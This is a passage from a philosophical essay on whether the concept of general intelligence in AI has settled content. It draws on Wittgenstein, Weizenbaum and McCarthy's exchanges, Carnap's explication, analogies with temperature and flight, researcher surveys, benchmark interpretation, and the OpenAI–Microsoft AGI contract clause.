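5. The general concept therefore has no settled content.

The concept of general intelligence has settled content, in this sense, if people can be right or wrong about whether a system has it, or about which of two systems has more. The conclusion that it is an unwarranted abstraction puts no limit on what machines will do. Someone who accepts that conclusion can still expect a machine to run a hospital next year, but would not explain the machine's success by saying it has a large amount of general intelligence.

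### Wittgenstein on games and everyday use

The first two premises come largely from Ludwig Wittgenstein's posthumous *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). Wittgenstein asked what board games, card games, ball games and the Olympic Games have in common, and told readers to look for a common feature rather than assume there must be one. Many games have winners, but a child who throws a ball against a wall and catches it isn't trying to beat anyone. Chess and tennis both take skill, but of very different kinds. He compared these overlapping similarities to those within a family, whose members may share a nose, a walk or a temper without all having any one feature in common.

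Bernard Suits replied in *The Grasshopper* (1978) that games do have something in common, because playing one is a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. Golfers, for example, accept a rule against carrying the ball to the hole. People still argue about exceptions, such as children dancing in a ring, but the definition covers far more than most of Wittgenstein's readers would have expected. Failing to notice a common feature is therefore weak evidence that there isn't one. Wittgenstein's example does show that a word can work well even if the things it describes share no common feature, so having a single word for intelligence in English is no evidence of a single principle behind it.

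Wittgenstein also advised philosophers who ask what knowledge or existence really is to check whether anyone uses the word that way in the activity it comes from. He wanted to bring words back from "their metaphysical to their everyday use". A farmer choosing a sheepdog has a use for the word "intelligent" and knows what would show that the choice was a mistake, but someone who asks whether a machine is intelligent as such, with no decision to make, may not know what would count as a mistake.

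Wittgenstein's argument doesn't rule out technical terms. He said that we can draw a boundary around "game" for a special purpose, and that people can reform their language for practical ends. He also equated meaning with use only for a large class of cases. He objected to words that have lost their old use and never acquired a new one. AI researchers therefore have to explain what use "general intelligence" has in their work, but his argument doesn't show that they can't.

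### Weizenbaum, McCarthy and "alien" intelligence

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, made a similar criticism from inside the field. He had written ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist, and the trust people placed in it alarmed him. In his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he argued that intelligence means nothing without a frame of reference that specifies the kind of thought and action involved.

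Weizenbaum thought that humans get that frame from growing up among other people. He wrote that "computers and men are not species of the same genus", according to Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Joseph Weizenbaum*, and that no computer could confront human problems in human terms.

John McCarthy, one of the organisers of the Dartmouth project, circulated a hostile review. He took the book's first main point to be that computers can't reason as powerfully as people. In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) denied saying this and quoted his own statement that he saw "no way to put a bound" on the intelligence a computer could in principle reach. He claimed instead that a computer gets its knowledge from a different experience of the world, so its intelligence must always be "alien" to ours in a certain range of human affairs.

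This answer is hard to reconcile with the rest of the book. If intelligence means nothing without a frame of reference, it is unclear what an unlimited *degree* of it would be. Weizenbaum may have meant that he saw no limit in any particular domain outside that human range. McCarthy complained that the book kept pairing assertions with counter-assertions. Sarasin (2022), who reread it more than forty years after the first German edition, also found it sweeping and contradictory.

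Two days after Weizenbaum's response, McCarthy's *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate* (1976) offered people who can neither see nor hear as a counter-example. They experience the world very differently, yet those who overcome their handicaps develop views of it "surprisingly similar" to other people's. McCarthy was right that a large difference in experience needn't make a mind alien. But people who are deaf and blind still get hungry, grow up in families and learn language from someone who cares for them. The example suggests that sight and hearing matter less than one might expect, but leaves open whether a mind could do without these other experiences.

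In *Some thoughts on Joe Weizenbaum's book* (1976), Benjamin Kuipers, then at MIT's AI laboratory, had already put the point in a testable form. He expected an "enormous cultural gulf" between people and any intelligent computer. He noted that social scientists can say a good deal about how much culture a psychiatrist or a judge needs to share with a client. Whether a computer should do either job would then be a technical question about how much of that culture it shares. On this view, the gulf can be wider for some jobs than for others, and it can shrink. Learning from a vast amount of human writing has presumably narrowed it for language models, even though they didn't grow up in a human culture.

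The two men were still arguing a decade later. McCarthy (1986), in *Reply to Weizenbaum*, set no limit on how well a program might come to understand people. He thought it might learn more about us by experiment than we know ourselves, just as we know more about bacteria and dogs than they do. He called this "just an opinion" and compared the dispute to one about whether humanity will ever travel to other galaxies. But McCarthy conceded more to Weizenbaum than he may have intended when he compared us to bacteria. A biologist can know everything about bacteria without living as one, and a machine could likewise know us thoroughly and still be alien in Weizenbaum's sense.

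### Living bodies and language games

Bruiger (2021) gives the fullest statement of the view that general intelligence is an abstraction, in *What Is Intelligence in the Context of AGI?* He argues that the concept is rooted in human experience but "supposedly freed from the embodiment" on which that experience depends. People first compared the intelligence of other people, then of animals and later of machines, and Legg and Hutter extended the comparison to any system. Each extension dropped something that earlier comparisons had relied on, such as a shared upbringing, similar senses or the need to stay alive. Bruiger says that a universal intelligence would need a universal environment, free of all particulars, although the idea of such an environment is itself human.

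Bruiger's concept of embodiment requires a stake in what happens as well as a body. An organism has a stake because it depends on its surroundings and has to keep rebuilding itself. A trainer can reward a dog with food because the dog already wants to eat. A reward makes no difference to a program that needs nothing, and Bruiger concludes that a mere tool has only the borrowed intelligence of its designer or user. AI researchers want a system that can pursue any goal it is given but has none of its own, which he suspects is a contradiction in terms.

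Bruiger's alternative departs from everyday speech even more than the researchers' definitions do. He defines intelligence biologically, as the ability to survive, and accepts that this makes every living thing intelligent. People could then no longer use the word to make the comparisons with one another that, by his own account, gave rise to the concept. The idea of borrowed intelligence also doesn't easily explain discoveries. When GPT-6 Astra helped to narrow the known gap between prime numbers, nothing was at stake for the model, but it couldn't have borrowed the result from its developers, because they didn't know it.

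*Asymmetric Communication* (Fenoglio, 2026) applies Wittgenstein's idea of a *language-game* to AGI. A language-game is an activity, such as giving orders or telling jokes, in which an utterance counts as a move that the participants can judge right or wrong. Fenoglio argues that when a person talks to a language model, only the person judges. The person decides whether an answer is correct and is accountable for acting on it, and an answer that no human takes up does not count as a move.

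Fenoglio concludes that intelligence belongs to people who make commitments and hold one another to them, and isn't a capacity that could move from a brain to a chip. On this view, expecting it in a machine is a *category mistake*, a term Ryle introduced with the example of a visitor who has seen all the colleges and libraries and then asks where the university is. In Fenoglio's account, greater ability wouldn't make a machine intelligent, because no behaviour can show that it occupies a position in which others can challenge and sanction it. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give machines such a position.

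McCarthy had faced a similar charge before, from the philosopher S. G. Shanker, who called AI a "category error" in a chapter of the essay collection *The Question of Artificial Intelligence*. In his review of the collection, McCarthy couldn't tell whether Shanker thought programs must remain worse than people at any activity. To show that something is impossible, he wrote, you have to prove theorems, as Gödel and Turing did, and he called Wittgenstein the "pioneer sinner" among those who hadn't done this. He invited critics to name the easiest task they thought a computer couldn't do.

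Fenoglio's claim is about a machine's standing among people, not its performance, so Fenoglio doesn't need to name a task. For the same reason, the claim doesn't challenge most definitions of AGI. Gubrud, who first used the term, wanted to know whether machines could run a mine or fly an aeroplane, and they could do both without making a commitment to anyone.

The claim is also doubtful as an account of how people ordinarily use the word "intelligent." English speakers call crows and chimpanzees intelligent without expecting them to justify their conclusions, so they don't seem to require judgment or responsibility for intelligence.

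### Carnap's conditions for a good replacement

Even if critics describe everyday use correctly, scientists don't have to follow it. Rudolf Carnap's *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950) explained when replacing an everyday concept with an exact one, which he called explication, is a good idea. He gave four conditions:

- **Similarity.** People can use the new concept in most of the cases where they used the old one, although considerable differences are acceptable.
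- **Exactness.** Clear rules connect the new concept with other scientific concepts.
- **Fruitfulness.** Scientists can use it to state many general laws or theorems.
- **Simplicity.** It is as simple as the other three conditions allow.

Carnap's example was "fish". People once called whales fish because they live in the sea. Zoologists adopted a narrower concept that excludes whales, because animals with gills and cold blood have much more in common with one another than sea creatures in general do. The older usage doesn't show that the zoologists were wrong. They have kept revising the concept, and many now avoid treating fish as a single natural group, because a lungfish is more closely related to a cow than to a salmon.

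The philosopher P. F. Strawson objected in 1963 that this procedure can change the subject. He said that offering an exact scientific definition to someone puzzled by an everyday concept is like giving a physiology textbook to a person who sighs that they wish they understood the human heart. His objection applies to a company that writes its own definition of AGI, satisfies it, and then tells the public that its machine is intelligent in the everyday sense, but not to a researcher who defines "intelligence" for use in a theorem.

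Most technical definitions of general intelligence pass Carnap's test of similarity, because he allowed large differences from the everyday concept. They still apply to most people and some animals, and still count coping with new situations as a sign of intelligence. They vary widely in exactness. Hassabis's definition of AGI leaves much unspecified, whereas Legg and Hutter's measure is exact once someone has chosen a reference machine. Their formula also fits on one line, although Carnap considered simplicity the least important of his four criteria.

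Researchers have some exact versions of the concept and some fruitful ones, but they don't yet have a universal version that is fruitful in Carnap's sense. Psychologists can use *g* to predict how people will do at school and at work, and Epoch AI can use its index to predict AI models' scores on many benchmarks. But nobody has a law that relates the two quantities, or one that covers people, crows and programs. Universal intelligence covers them all and has led to theorems, but some of the most important, by Leike and Hutter, show how much its ranking depends on an arbitrary choice.

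### Height, temperature and usefulness

Someone who believes in general intelligence can accept that whether a person counts as "intelligent" depends on the comparison and the setting. The same is true of "tall", since a tall jockey may be shorter than a short basketball player. Height in centimetres doesn't depend on who else is being measured, and it explains why both descriptions are true. Perhaps intelligence is also a quantity, and the everyday adjective only compares amounts of it.

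But some adjectives that depend on the setting don't describe an underlying quantity the way "tall" describes height. A corkscrew is useful at a picnic and an umbrella is useful in the rain, but neither has an amount of usefulness apart from what people want to do. Whether the critics or the realists are right depends on whether intelligence is more like usefulness or height. Studying how people talk won't settle this, because "tall" and "useful" both shift with the setting in much the same way.

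The history of temperature shows how scientists can settle whether an abstraction is warranted. How warm something feels depends on the person, and even on the hand. If you hold one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then put both in lukewarm water, it feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second. Early thermometers only partly solved this problem. If an instrument maker marks the freezing and boiling points of water on a mercury thermometer and a sealed alcohol one, then divides each scale evenly, their readings will differ by several degrees between those points. A sceptic in 1750 could have said that there was no single true temperature, only what each instrument showed.

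The sceptic would have been wrong. When two objects touch, heat flows from the hotter to the colder until neither warms the other. If each of two objects has reached this balance with a third, they are also in balance with each other. Objects therefore fall into a single order, whatever the thermometer contains. In the nineteenth century William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, went further and used the theory of heat engines to define a scale that doesn't depend on any particular substance. For an ideal engine that takes in heat $Q_h$ at a high temperature $T_h$ and gives off heat $Q_c$ at a low temperature $T_c$,

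$$\frac{T_c}{T_h}=\frac{Q_c}{Q_h}$$

If the two temperatures are 400 and 300 kelvin, the engine gives off 75 joules of heat for every 100 it takes in, whether it contains steam or air.

Researchers have found nothing comparable for intelligence. A person may be ahead of a program in vision and behind it in mathematics, and no further process combines the two into a single ranking. Two thermometers may differ by a few degrees and still rank two baths in the same order, whereas changing the reference machine can reverse the order of two agents. No theory determines which reference machine is correct. This is good evidence for the fourth premise, that nothing else fixes the meaning, but the sceptic of 1750 had equally good evidence for the same claim about temperature. Realists can reasonably say that a theory may still come, but they can't yet be as confident as physicists, who have found theirs.

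The third premise, that researchers leave out human purposes and settings, is true of Legg and Hutter's measure but not of many other definitions. OpenAI's charter refers to economically valuable work, which depends on what people will pay for. Chollet asks researchers to state a scope, and Majumdar asks for a distribution of tasks. Both supply the frame of reference that Weizenbaum said was missing. Definitions of this kind can therefore have settled content.

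### Birds and aircraft

AI researchers often compare their work with the invention of the aeroplane. Engineers didn't need to copy feathers, because the same physics applies to a gull and an airliner. The lift on a wing is

$$L=\tfrac12\,\rho\,v^2\,S\,C_L$$

Here $\rho$ is the density of the air, $v$ the speed, $S$ the area of the wings, and $C_L$ a number that depends mainly on the wing's shape and its angle to the air. In level flight, lift equals weight. So if an aircraft carries 100 times as much weight per square metre of wing as a bird, and the air density and $C_L$ are the same, it has to fly ten times as fast. Treating flight as separate from birds lets engineers use measurements of one flying thing to predict how another will behave.

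Bruiger replies that birds and aeroplanes have more in common than aerodynamics. Both move because some creature wants to get from one place to another, so flight, like intelligence, is grounded in biological needs. He adds that a baseball pitcher and a pitching machine do "the same" thing only because the word "pitching" hides the differences between them, and he suspects that the word "thinking" also hides differences. Fenoglio concludes instead that flying doesn't make an aeroplane a bird, and that doing the same job doesn't prove two things have the same nature.

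Flight doesn't require needs, however. A paper dart and a spinning sycamore seed both get lift from the air, and neither has a purpose of its own. Fenoglio is right that aeroplanes aren't birds, but engineers claimed only that aeroplanes could fly. Fenoglio also cites cars and horses as a case where a new technology extended what people could do without replacing the original. Horses still exist, but cars and tractors took over most of their work, and the difference between engines and muscles didn't prevent this.

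A better reason to doubt the comparison with flight is that people have no equally simple way to tell whether something is intelligent. They could tell that something was flying by watching it stay up, long before anyone understood lift. Much of the argument about AI is over what would count as intelligence.

A shared theory of flight also doesn't rank the things that fly. A hummingbird can hover, and an albatross can soar for hours. An airliner can do neither, but it can carry hundreds of people. Nobody measures how much general flight each of them has. Bengio's hope for a few principles behind all intelligence could therefore come true without providing a single scale for ranking minds. The comparison with flight supports the realists' case for a common principle, but they need a separate argument for the scale.

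### A hidden common nature

Another reply to the critics is that a word can refer to something before anybody knows what that thing is. Hilary Putnam defended this view in "The Meaning of 'Meaning'" (1975) by imagining Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the liquid in its lakes looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical formula, which he called XYZ. In 1750 nobody on either planet could have told the two liquids apart. Putnam argued that "water" on Earth still referred to H₂O and not to XYZ, because people used the word to mean the liquid in their own lakes and rivers, and anything else of the same kind.

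If "intelligence" works like "water", everyday use only picks out samples, and the nature of those samples determines what the word refers to. Researchers could then discover what general intelligence is, just as chemists discovered what water is, and the fourth premise would be false. McCarthy listed Putnam's work on natural kinds as relevant to AI, and Maudlin's comparison of intelligence to gold depends on the same idea.

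The case of jade showed that samples may turn out to have no single nature. But even a perfect set of samples can leave it unclear which nature people mean. A glass of water is also a sample of liquid, of drink and of things that contain hydrogen. Philosophers call this the *qua problem*, from the Latin for "as", because we have to know whether to treat the glass *as* a sample of water, of liquid or of something else. Chemists had a good reason to choose molecular structure, since it explains how water boils, freezes and dissolves salt. A clever person is likewise a sample of primates, speakers, predictors and reward seekers. Agüera y Arcas builds his theory on prediction and Sutton on reward, and pointing at more clever people won't show which of them has found the nature that the word refers to.

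Putnam's view could also imply that a machine isn't intelligent even if it does everything people do. Suppose scientists discover that something peculiar to living nerve cells explains human intelligence. Such a machine would then be like XYZ, which behaves like water but isn't water. Legg and Hutter avoid this risk because they define intelligence by results, whatever the system is made of. But they can't also use Putnam's reply, since on his view behaving like the samples isn't enough. A researcher who waits for science to reveal the nature of intelligence may therefore reach the opposite conclusion about the same machine from one who decides in advance that only results count.

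### "It won because it was intelligent"

*The Futility of Intelligence*, a post by the user XiXiDu on the forum LessWrong, argues that "intelligence" doesn't explain anything, which might otherwise justify using the concept without a definition. The post adapts an essay by Yudkowsky against using "emergence" as an explanation. XiXiDu asks what anyone learns from hearing that an AI would have an advantage because of its "intelligence", and suggests two exercises. One is to delete the word from a prediction, such as that an AI will use its superhuman intelligence to invent nanotechnology, and see whether anything is missing. The other is to replace the word with "magic".

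Bruiger makes the same complaint with a joke from Molière, in which opium puts people to sleep because it contains a "dormitive principle". If we infer intelligence from success, using it to explain that success adds no information.

One commenter replied to XiXiDu that intelligence can explain an outcome in the same way that speed can. Saying that a cheetah won a race because it was fast explains something, since it might instead have won because of a head start or lazy opponents. Similarly, "General Lee won his battles because he was intelligent" tells us that he didn't just have more soldiers, better weapons or good luck. Fuller explanations exist, in terms of muscles or brain cells, but we don't always need them, just as an account of the First World War doesn't need to begin with the electrons in Gavrilo Princip's brain.

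A second commenter pointed out that it is hard to measure a general's ability except by seeing who wins. Suppose a general wins four evenly matched battles in a row. One in sixteen ordinary generals would do that by luck. The first commenter thought this made it about 93 per cent likely that the general was skilled, if skill and luck were equally likely to begin with. On the assumption that a skilled general always wins, the exact figure is 16/17, or 94 per cent. But if only one general in a hundred is that skilled, the probability is

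$$\frac{0.01\times 1}{0.01\times 1+0.99\times\frac{1}{16}}\approx 0.14$$

The same four victories now leave an 86 per cent chance that the general was lucky. Even a skilled general may be good only at tactics. To find out whether the ability is broader, the first commenter proposed looking at the general's chess skill and West Point grades, the kind of evidence Spearman used.

"It won because it was intelligent" therefore explains a victory if we have evidence of intelligence besides the victory itself, and if the explanation leads us to expect success elsewhere. When an AI model does well on a new benchmark, its scores on older ones can supply that evidence. A machine that nobody has built has no such record, so XiXiDu's exercises are a fair test of predictions about it. Anyone making such a prediction needs to say what else the machine would be good at and how it would get its results.

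The first commenter also argued for a general ability by comparing people with dogs. A dog couldn't command an army even if you read it Clausewitz's *On War*, and it would be just as bad at chess, mathematics and cookery. People didn't evolve a separate faculty for submarine warfare, so it is natural to say that we have some general ability that dogs lack. The commenter expected a superhuman machine to have the same kind of advantage over us that we have over dogs.

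The second commenter doubted that it would. They imagined a visitor from another Earth, where people can hold fifteen things in mind at once instead of about seven, live to 140 and study until they are 45. The visitor might take over our world, or might attract some attention in politics and achieve nothing more. Extra intelligence could bring large gains at first and smaller ones once a person understands the basics of how things work.

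The dog example is convincing evidence of a broad difference between two species. It doesn't show that the difference is a single quantity, because people have language, hands, long childhoods and libraries as well as larger brains for their size. It also doesn't show how much a mind would gain by going as far beyond us as we are beyond dogs. The two commenters disagree about a matter of fact, so they would still disagree about the visitor if they stopped using the word "intelligence".

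### Keep, improve, replace or abandon

People who decide that a concept is defective can keep it anyway, improve it, replace it or abandon it. The right choice may depend on who is using the concept. When someone tells a friend that the new neighbour is intelligent, both know roughly what to expect, so they can keep using the concept as it is.

To improve the concept, a researcher can follow Carnap and specify the tasks, standards and resources that a claim of general intelligence refers to. Astronomers did something similar in 2006, when they defined "planet" in a way that excluded Pluto. The definition was partly a convention and did not change predictions of Pluto's position, but it allowed astronomers to agree on how to classify new objects.

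Replacing the term "general intelligence" with, for example, "generality" or "superhuman adaptable intelligence" removes the association with psychologists' *g*. But researchers still have to choose which tasks to include, which is what made the old term contentious.

Gatley would abandon the concept in schools. The worry about teachers' prejudices doesn't carry over directly to AI, because it concerns pupils who may study less if their teachers have a low opinion of them. The question of whether more specific words would serve as well does apply to AI. A teacher can say that a pupil learns fractions quickly but struggles with essays, and someone choosing a model to write software can look at how well each one writes software. An economist who wants to know whether a single system could replace many separate ones does need a word for breadth, though it needn't be "intelligence".

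Critics who give up the concept would also lose a way to object when others misapply it. A side issue in McCarthy's exchange with Weizenbaum illustrates this. Weizenbaum wrote that lobotomy "cures" some mental disorders, with the word in quotation marks, and asked at what price. McCarthy preferred to say that lobotomy *doesn't* cure people, if it is true that it destroys essential parts of their personalities. He didn't want to surrender a good word to those who misapplied it. Similarly, if a company's system passes the company's own test of AGI, a critic could say that the test is a poor measure of intelligence. But that objection assumes there is something for the test to measure, so a critic who holds that general intelligence has no settled content can't make it, or insist that the machine really lacks general intelligence.

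The philosopher Martin Stokhof's phrase "travelling concepts" suits words like "intelligence", which move between everyday life and science. This movement can be harmless. A porter holding a motionless suitcase does no work on it in the physicist's sense, but nobody concludes that he shouldn't be paid. "Intelligence" has gone from ordinary conversation to mental tests, then to AI, and back to the public in company announcements. Someone who reads that a machine has human-level general intelligence may infer that it has good judgment or can safely look after a child, although the researchers may have tested only its mathematics, programming and puzzle-solving.

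## What the concept does inside the field

AI companies put general intelligence in their mission statements, but most researchers who answered a recent survey didn't see developing even intelligent systems as a research goal. *Research Community Perspectives on “Intelligence” and Large Language Models* (Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2025) reports complete answers from 303 researchers in fields that included natural language processing (the study of software that handles human language), machine learning, cognitive science, linguistics and neuroscience. Of these, 49 (16.2 per cent) saw developing intelligent systems as a research goal, and about 29 per cent considered current language systems intelligent.

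The survey came out in July 2025, so it doesn't show how many respondents would call the systems of late 2026 intelligent. Respondents also came from several fields, and people who finish a questionnaire about the word "intelligence" may care about it more than their colleagues do. The 16.2 per cent is therefore a poor guide to opinion inside the companies that build the largest models.

Respondents who wanted to develop intelligent systems were more likely to think that current systems were intelligent. This may be because being impressed by language models gives people a reason to think the goal is achievable, or because people who have already chosen the goal are quicker to see progress towards it.

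Respondents agreed most on generalisation, adaptability and reasoning as criteria of intelligence. Some of this agreement may be only verbal. Bender's encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) separates three things researchers mean by generalisation. A spam filter generalises in a modest sense if it catches spam that its developers kept out of its training data. Its algorithm generalises in another sense if it can also learn to sort X-rays, although each trained system still does one job. The most ambitious sense is learning as flexibly as people do. Two respondents could therefore both call generalisation essential to intelligence but disagree about whether the spam filter generalises.

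### Benchmarks, scaling and failures

Oldenburg and colleagues argue that researchers' unstated views of intelligence affect how they test AI systems and what they conclude from the results. A realist, who thinks intelligence is one universal capacity, has a reason to combine scores in law, medicine and mathematics into a single total. A pluralist, who thinks it is many capacities with no common measure, would rather test each one separately. The FANToM benchmark, for example, tests only whether a model can keep track of what different people know and believe.

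However, a benchmark is an unreliable guide to its designer's beliefs. Oldenburg and colleagues list ARC-AGI as a realist test, but Chollet, who designed it, rejects a single absolute scale of intelligence. Combining scores doesn't require believing in a single ability either. Schools average pupils' marks in history and chemistry, and an AI developer may publish a total simply because customers want one number.

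Realists and pluralists also interpret *scaling laws* differently. These laws describe how models improve as developers use more computing power and data. Typically, each tenfold increase in computing power cuts a model's error at predicting text by about the same proportion. Oldenburg and colleagues say that realists see this steady improvement as progress towards a universal form of intelligence, whereas pluralists see models getting better at whatever developers chose to measure.

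Oldenburg and colleagues illustrate the disagreement with two papers. In 2023, Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft wrote that GPT-4 could reasonably count as an early and incomplete AGI. In 2021, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell had warned against treating every narrow success as a first step towards general intelligence, repeating the engineer Stuart Dreyfus's joke that this was like crediting the first monkey to climb a tree with progress towards the moon. Oldenburg and colleagues present these as opposite interpretations of the same data, but Mitchell was writing two years before GPT-4 came out, so the papers show only that both attitudes exist.

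Some disagreements that look philosophical are partly about how answers are scored. Realists have pointed to abilities that seem to appear suddenly in larger models, and pluralists reply that strict scoring can make steady progress look sudden. Suppose a model gets credit for a ten-digit answer only if every digit is right. If its accuracy on each digit rises from 80 to 90 to 99 per cent, its share of correct answers rises from about 11 to 35 to 90 per cent. Researchers can check for this effect by scoring each digit separately, and a realist could accept what they find.

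Weaknesses are harder to interpret. Bubeck and colleagues described GPT-4's trouble with long-term planning as a missing component that engineers could supply, while pluralists tend to see such failures as signs that the models work fundamentally differently from people. Later models provide a partial test, since a weakness that disappears after more of the same training was probably an engineering problem. In Kelly and colleagues' test of easy questions, most of the mistakes models still made in 2026 involved visual perception, where extra reasoning helped least. Realists could be right about some failures and pluralists about others.

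Oldenburg and colleagues extend the contrast to risk. They expect realists to worry about superintelligence, look for safety methods that work everywhere and support regulation based on a model's general capability. Pluralists would worry more about particular harms, such as biased decisions in criminal justice, and want separate rules for each use. Their example of the pluralist approach is the European Union's AI Act, which classifies systems by how people use them. But the Act also has rules for general-purpose models, with extra duties for those that pose systemic risks, so its drafters apparently thought the two approaches were compatible. Someone may also work on biased sentencing software because it is harming people now, without having any theory of intelligence.

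Oldenburg and colleagues base their whole analysis on selected papers and the assumptions they find in them. Their framework allows for mixed positions, such as believing in one underlying process but testing abilities separately because nobody has a good general test. This is realistic, but almost any combination of belief and practice then fits the framework. A survey could test the framework by asking researchers what they think intelligence is and then asking them to interpret the same set of results. Until someone does this, the framework is more useful for describing the positions a researcher could take than for explaining why researchers disagree.

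### Whose values the definitions express

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call intelligence a *thick concept*, which is philosophers' term for a concept that, like health, people use both to describe and to evaluate. Defining AGI also involves judging which machines are worth building, so people with different values will tend to define it differently.

The classification by Morris and colleagues leaves out physical tasks. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues find this puzzling, since physical tasks seem no harder to specify and test than mental ones. They say that ranking the mental above the physical is a value judgment. OpenAI's charter refers to "economically valuable work". If this means paid work, it includes childcare by a nanny but not by a parent.

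They accept such choices but object that a few companies make them on everyone's behalf and present them as technical decisions. They want the public to take part, which would still leave plenty of room for objective measurement. Doctors rely on a value judgment when they treat pain as bad for health, but whether a drug relieves pain is a factual question. Similarly, the public could help decide which tasks matter, and researchers could then find out which of them a machine can do.

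Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, also objects to the broader term "artificial intelligence". Bender says it was a marketing term from the start, chosen by the Dartmouth proposers to tie together various problems, appeal to their funder and distance their work from cybernetics, Norbert Wiener's rival study of control and communication in animals and machines. The term now covers programs that predict protein shapes, play chess, recommend products, match photographs of faces and hold conversations. Bender argues that grouping these programs suggests that one flexible technology does all these things, when they are separate systems built for different purposes.

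The label "AI" can be misleading because it covers many different products. AlphaFold's success with proteins, for example, is not a good reason to believe that a chatbot gives sound medical advice. But the differences between products are a weaker argument against the generality of the chatbot itself, since a single language model can translate, write programs and answer science questions.

### What the history of testing can show

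Bender also calls human intelligence "an ill-defined concept, based on race science", and cites Gould, who accused psychologists of treating a statistic as a thing in the head. The history of intelligence testing is bad, but not all of it was based on race science. Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon designed their 1905 test to find French schoolchildren who needed extra help, and Binet opposed the idea that a child's intelligence was fixed. Henry Goddard and Lewis Terman, who adapted the test for Americans, were eugenicists. In 1923 the psychologist Carl Brigham used US Army test results to argue that immigrants from northern Europe were more intelligent than those from the south and east. He withdrew the argument in 1930, saying his study was without foundation.

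Defenders of intelligence research can reply that a concept's origins don't settle whether it is valid. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", introduced the statistical idea of correlation, which critics of intelligence tests use too. The everyday concept of intelligence is also older than the tests, so it can't have come from race science.

The history is still useful because it shows how such research can go wrong. Brigham concluded that the army tests had combined scores for unlike abilities, and that existing tests couldn't support comparisons between people raised with different languages and customs. Researchers who give the same test to people and machines face a similar problem, because the two have even less background in common.

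Blili-Hamelin and colleagues mention criticisms of the tests themselves. Teachers' expectations can affect pupils' scores, as can a pupil's fear of confirming a stereotype, although attempts to reproduce the stereotype effect have had mixed results. Disability advocates add that standard tests ignore what people can do with ordinary social support. These criticisms bear more directly on the tests' validity than Goddard's politics do, because if they are right, two people with equal ability could get different scores.

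### A concept that people may never agree on

In 1956 the philosopher W. B. Gallie described *essentially contested concepts*, which people use both to describe and to praise, and whose proper use they dispute endlessly. One of his examples was democracy. One person may value the power to remove a government while another values equal participation, and they won't agree on how democratic a country is just by learning more about how it works.

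*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, June 2026) argues that AGI has several features of what Gallie called an essentially contested concept, but it doesn't claim a complete match. Gallie required the rival parties to recognise a shared example of the thing they disagree about, and the paper leaves open whether the parties to the AGI debate do. Human beings are the obvious candidate, but LeCun denies that humans have general intelligence.

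Aguilera Briones thinks that without an agreed definition, whoever sets the threshold for AGI has the power to decide when to announce its arrival. The announcement may raise a company's value or lead governments to act. Aguilera Briones also notes that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has questioned the term's usefulness while the company raises money on the promise of building AGI.

Aguilera Briones tests one claim against five definitions of AGI to show how much the definition matters. The claim is that generative AI already counts as AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many mental tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held under a definition based on performance but failed under three others, based on levels of capability, a psychological profile of abilities, and efficient learning. It could not be settled under an economic definition without evidence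 that the systems could replace workers. Aguilera Briones chose and scored the definitions alone, so another assessor might reach different verdicts.

Forecasts are similarly sensitive to wording. In one survey of experts that the paper cites, the median date was 2047 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The first question was about tasks and the second about occupations, but a machine that could do every task could presumably do every job. The 69-year difference is hard to explain unless people were responding partly to the phrasing. These forecasts also predate the systems of 2026.

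Better machines could nevertheless end much of the disagreement about whether a machine has general intelligence. The definitions lead to different verdicts on a system that is ahead of people in some respects and behind them in others. A machine that did every human job, learned as efficiently as people and had no unusually weak abilities would satisfy all of them, though people who say that intelligence requires consciousness might still object.

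A company's interest in a definition does not make the definition wrong. Aguilera Briones accepts that a criterion from someone who profits by it "is not thereby false", but thinks it needs independent checking before it becomes a public standard. The same precaution is sensible when a drug company proposes a definition of a disease.

### Counting work and money

Some people avoid arguments about intelligence by defining the goal as something they can count. In 2005 the computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed an employment test, which measures progress by the fraction of ordinary human jobs that machines can do acceptably. In 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Michael Bhaskar proposed testing whether a machine could turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months.

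A lucky gambler could pass that second test. In a fair game, no betting strategy has more than a one in ten chance of multiplying its stake by ten before losing everything. But if 100 programs each bet the whole $100,000 on a one in ten chance of turning it into $1 million, about ten of them would pass. A tester would need to see repeated successes, and to decide whether a program that was good only at trading shares should count.

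The standard in OpenAI's charter, "most economically valuable work", depends on prices, so a machine could stop meeting it without losing any ability. Suppose customers spend $60 billion a year on work that a machine does better than people, and $40 billion on all other work. The machine covers 60 per cent of the total, so it qualifies. If cheaper machines then cut the price of the first kind of work to $15 billion, the machine covers only about 27 per cent of the new $55 billion total and no longer qualifies. Measuring value at the prices of a fixed year would avoid this, but someone would have to choose the year and decide how to price work that nobody did then.

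### The AGI clause

For several years, a great deal of money depended on the definition of AGI. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traces OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft to 2019, when OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" and make Microsoft its preferred partner in selling them. Under the AGI clause, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI.

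The definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter was too loose for a contract. In December 2024 *The Information* reported that, under a 2023 agreement, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total.

Earning $100 billion is a poor definition of general intelligence. A program that only chose advertisements might earn that much, while a machine that could do every human job might earn much less if competitors sold similar machines cheaply. The definition makes more sense as a term in a contract, because Microsoft would not lose its rights until the investors could collect what OpenAI had promised them.

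The companies changed the procedure in October 2025 so that an independent panel of experts would have to verify OpenAI's declaration of AGI. Microsoft told investors that month that its share of OpenAI's revenue and its exclusive rights would "continue until AGI or through 2030". In a joint statement in February 2026, the companies said that the contractual definition and the process for applying it hadn't changed.

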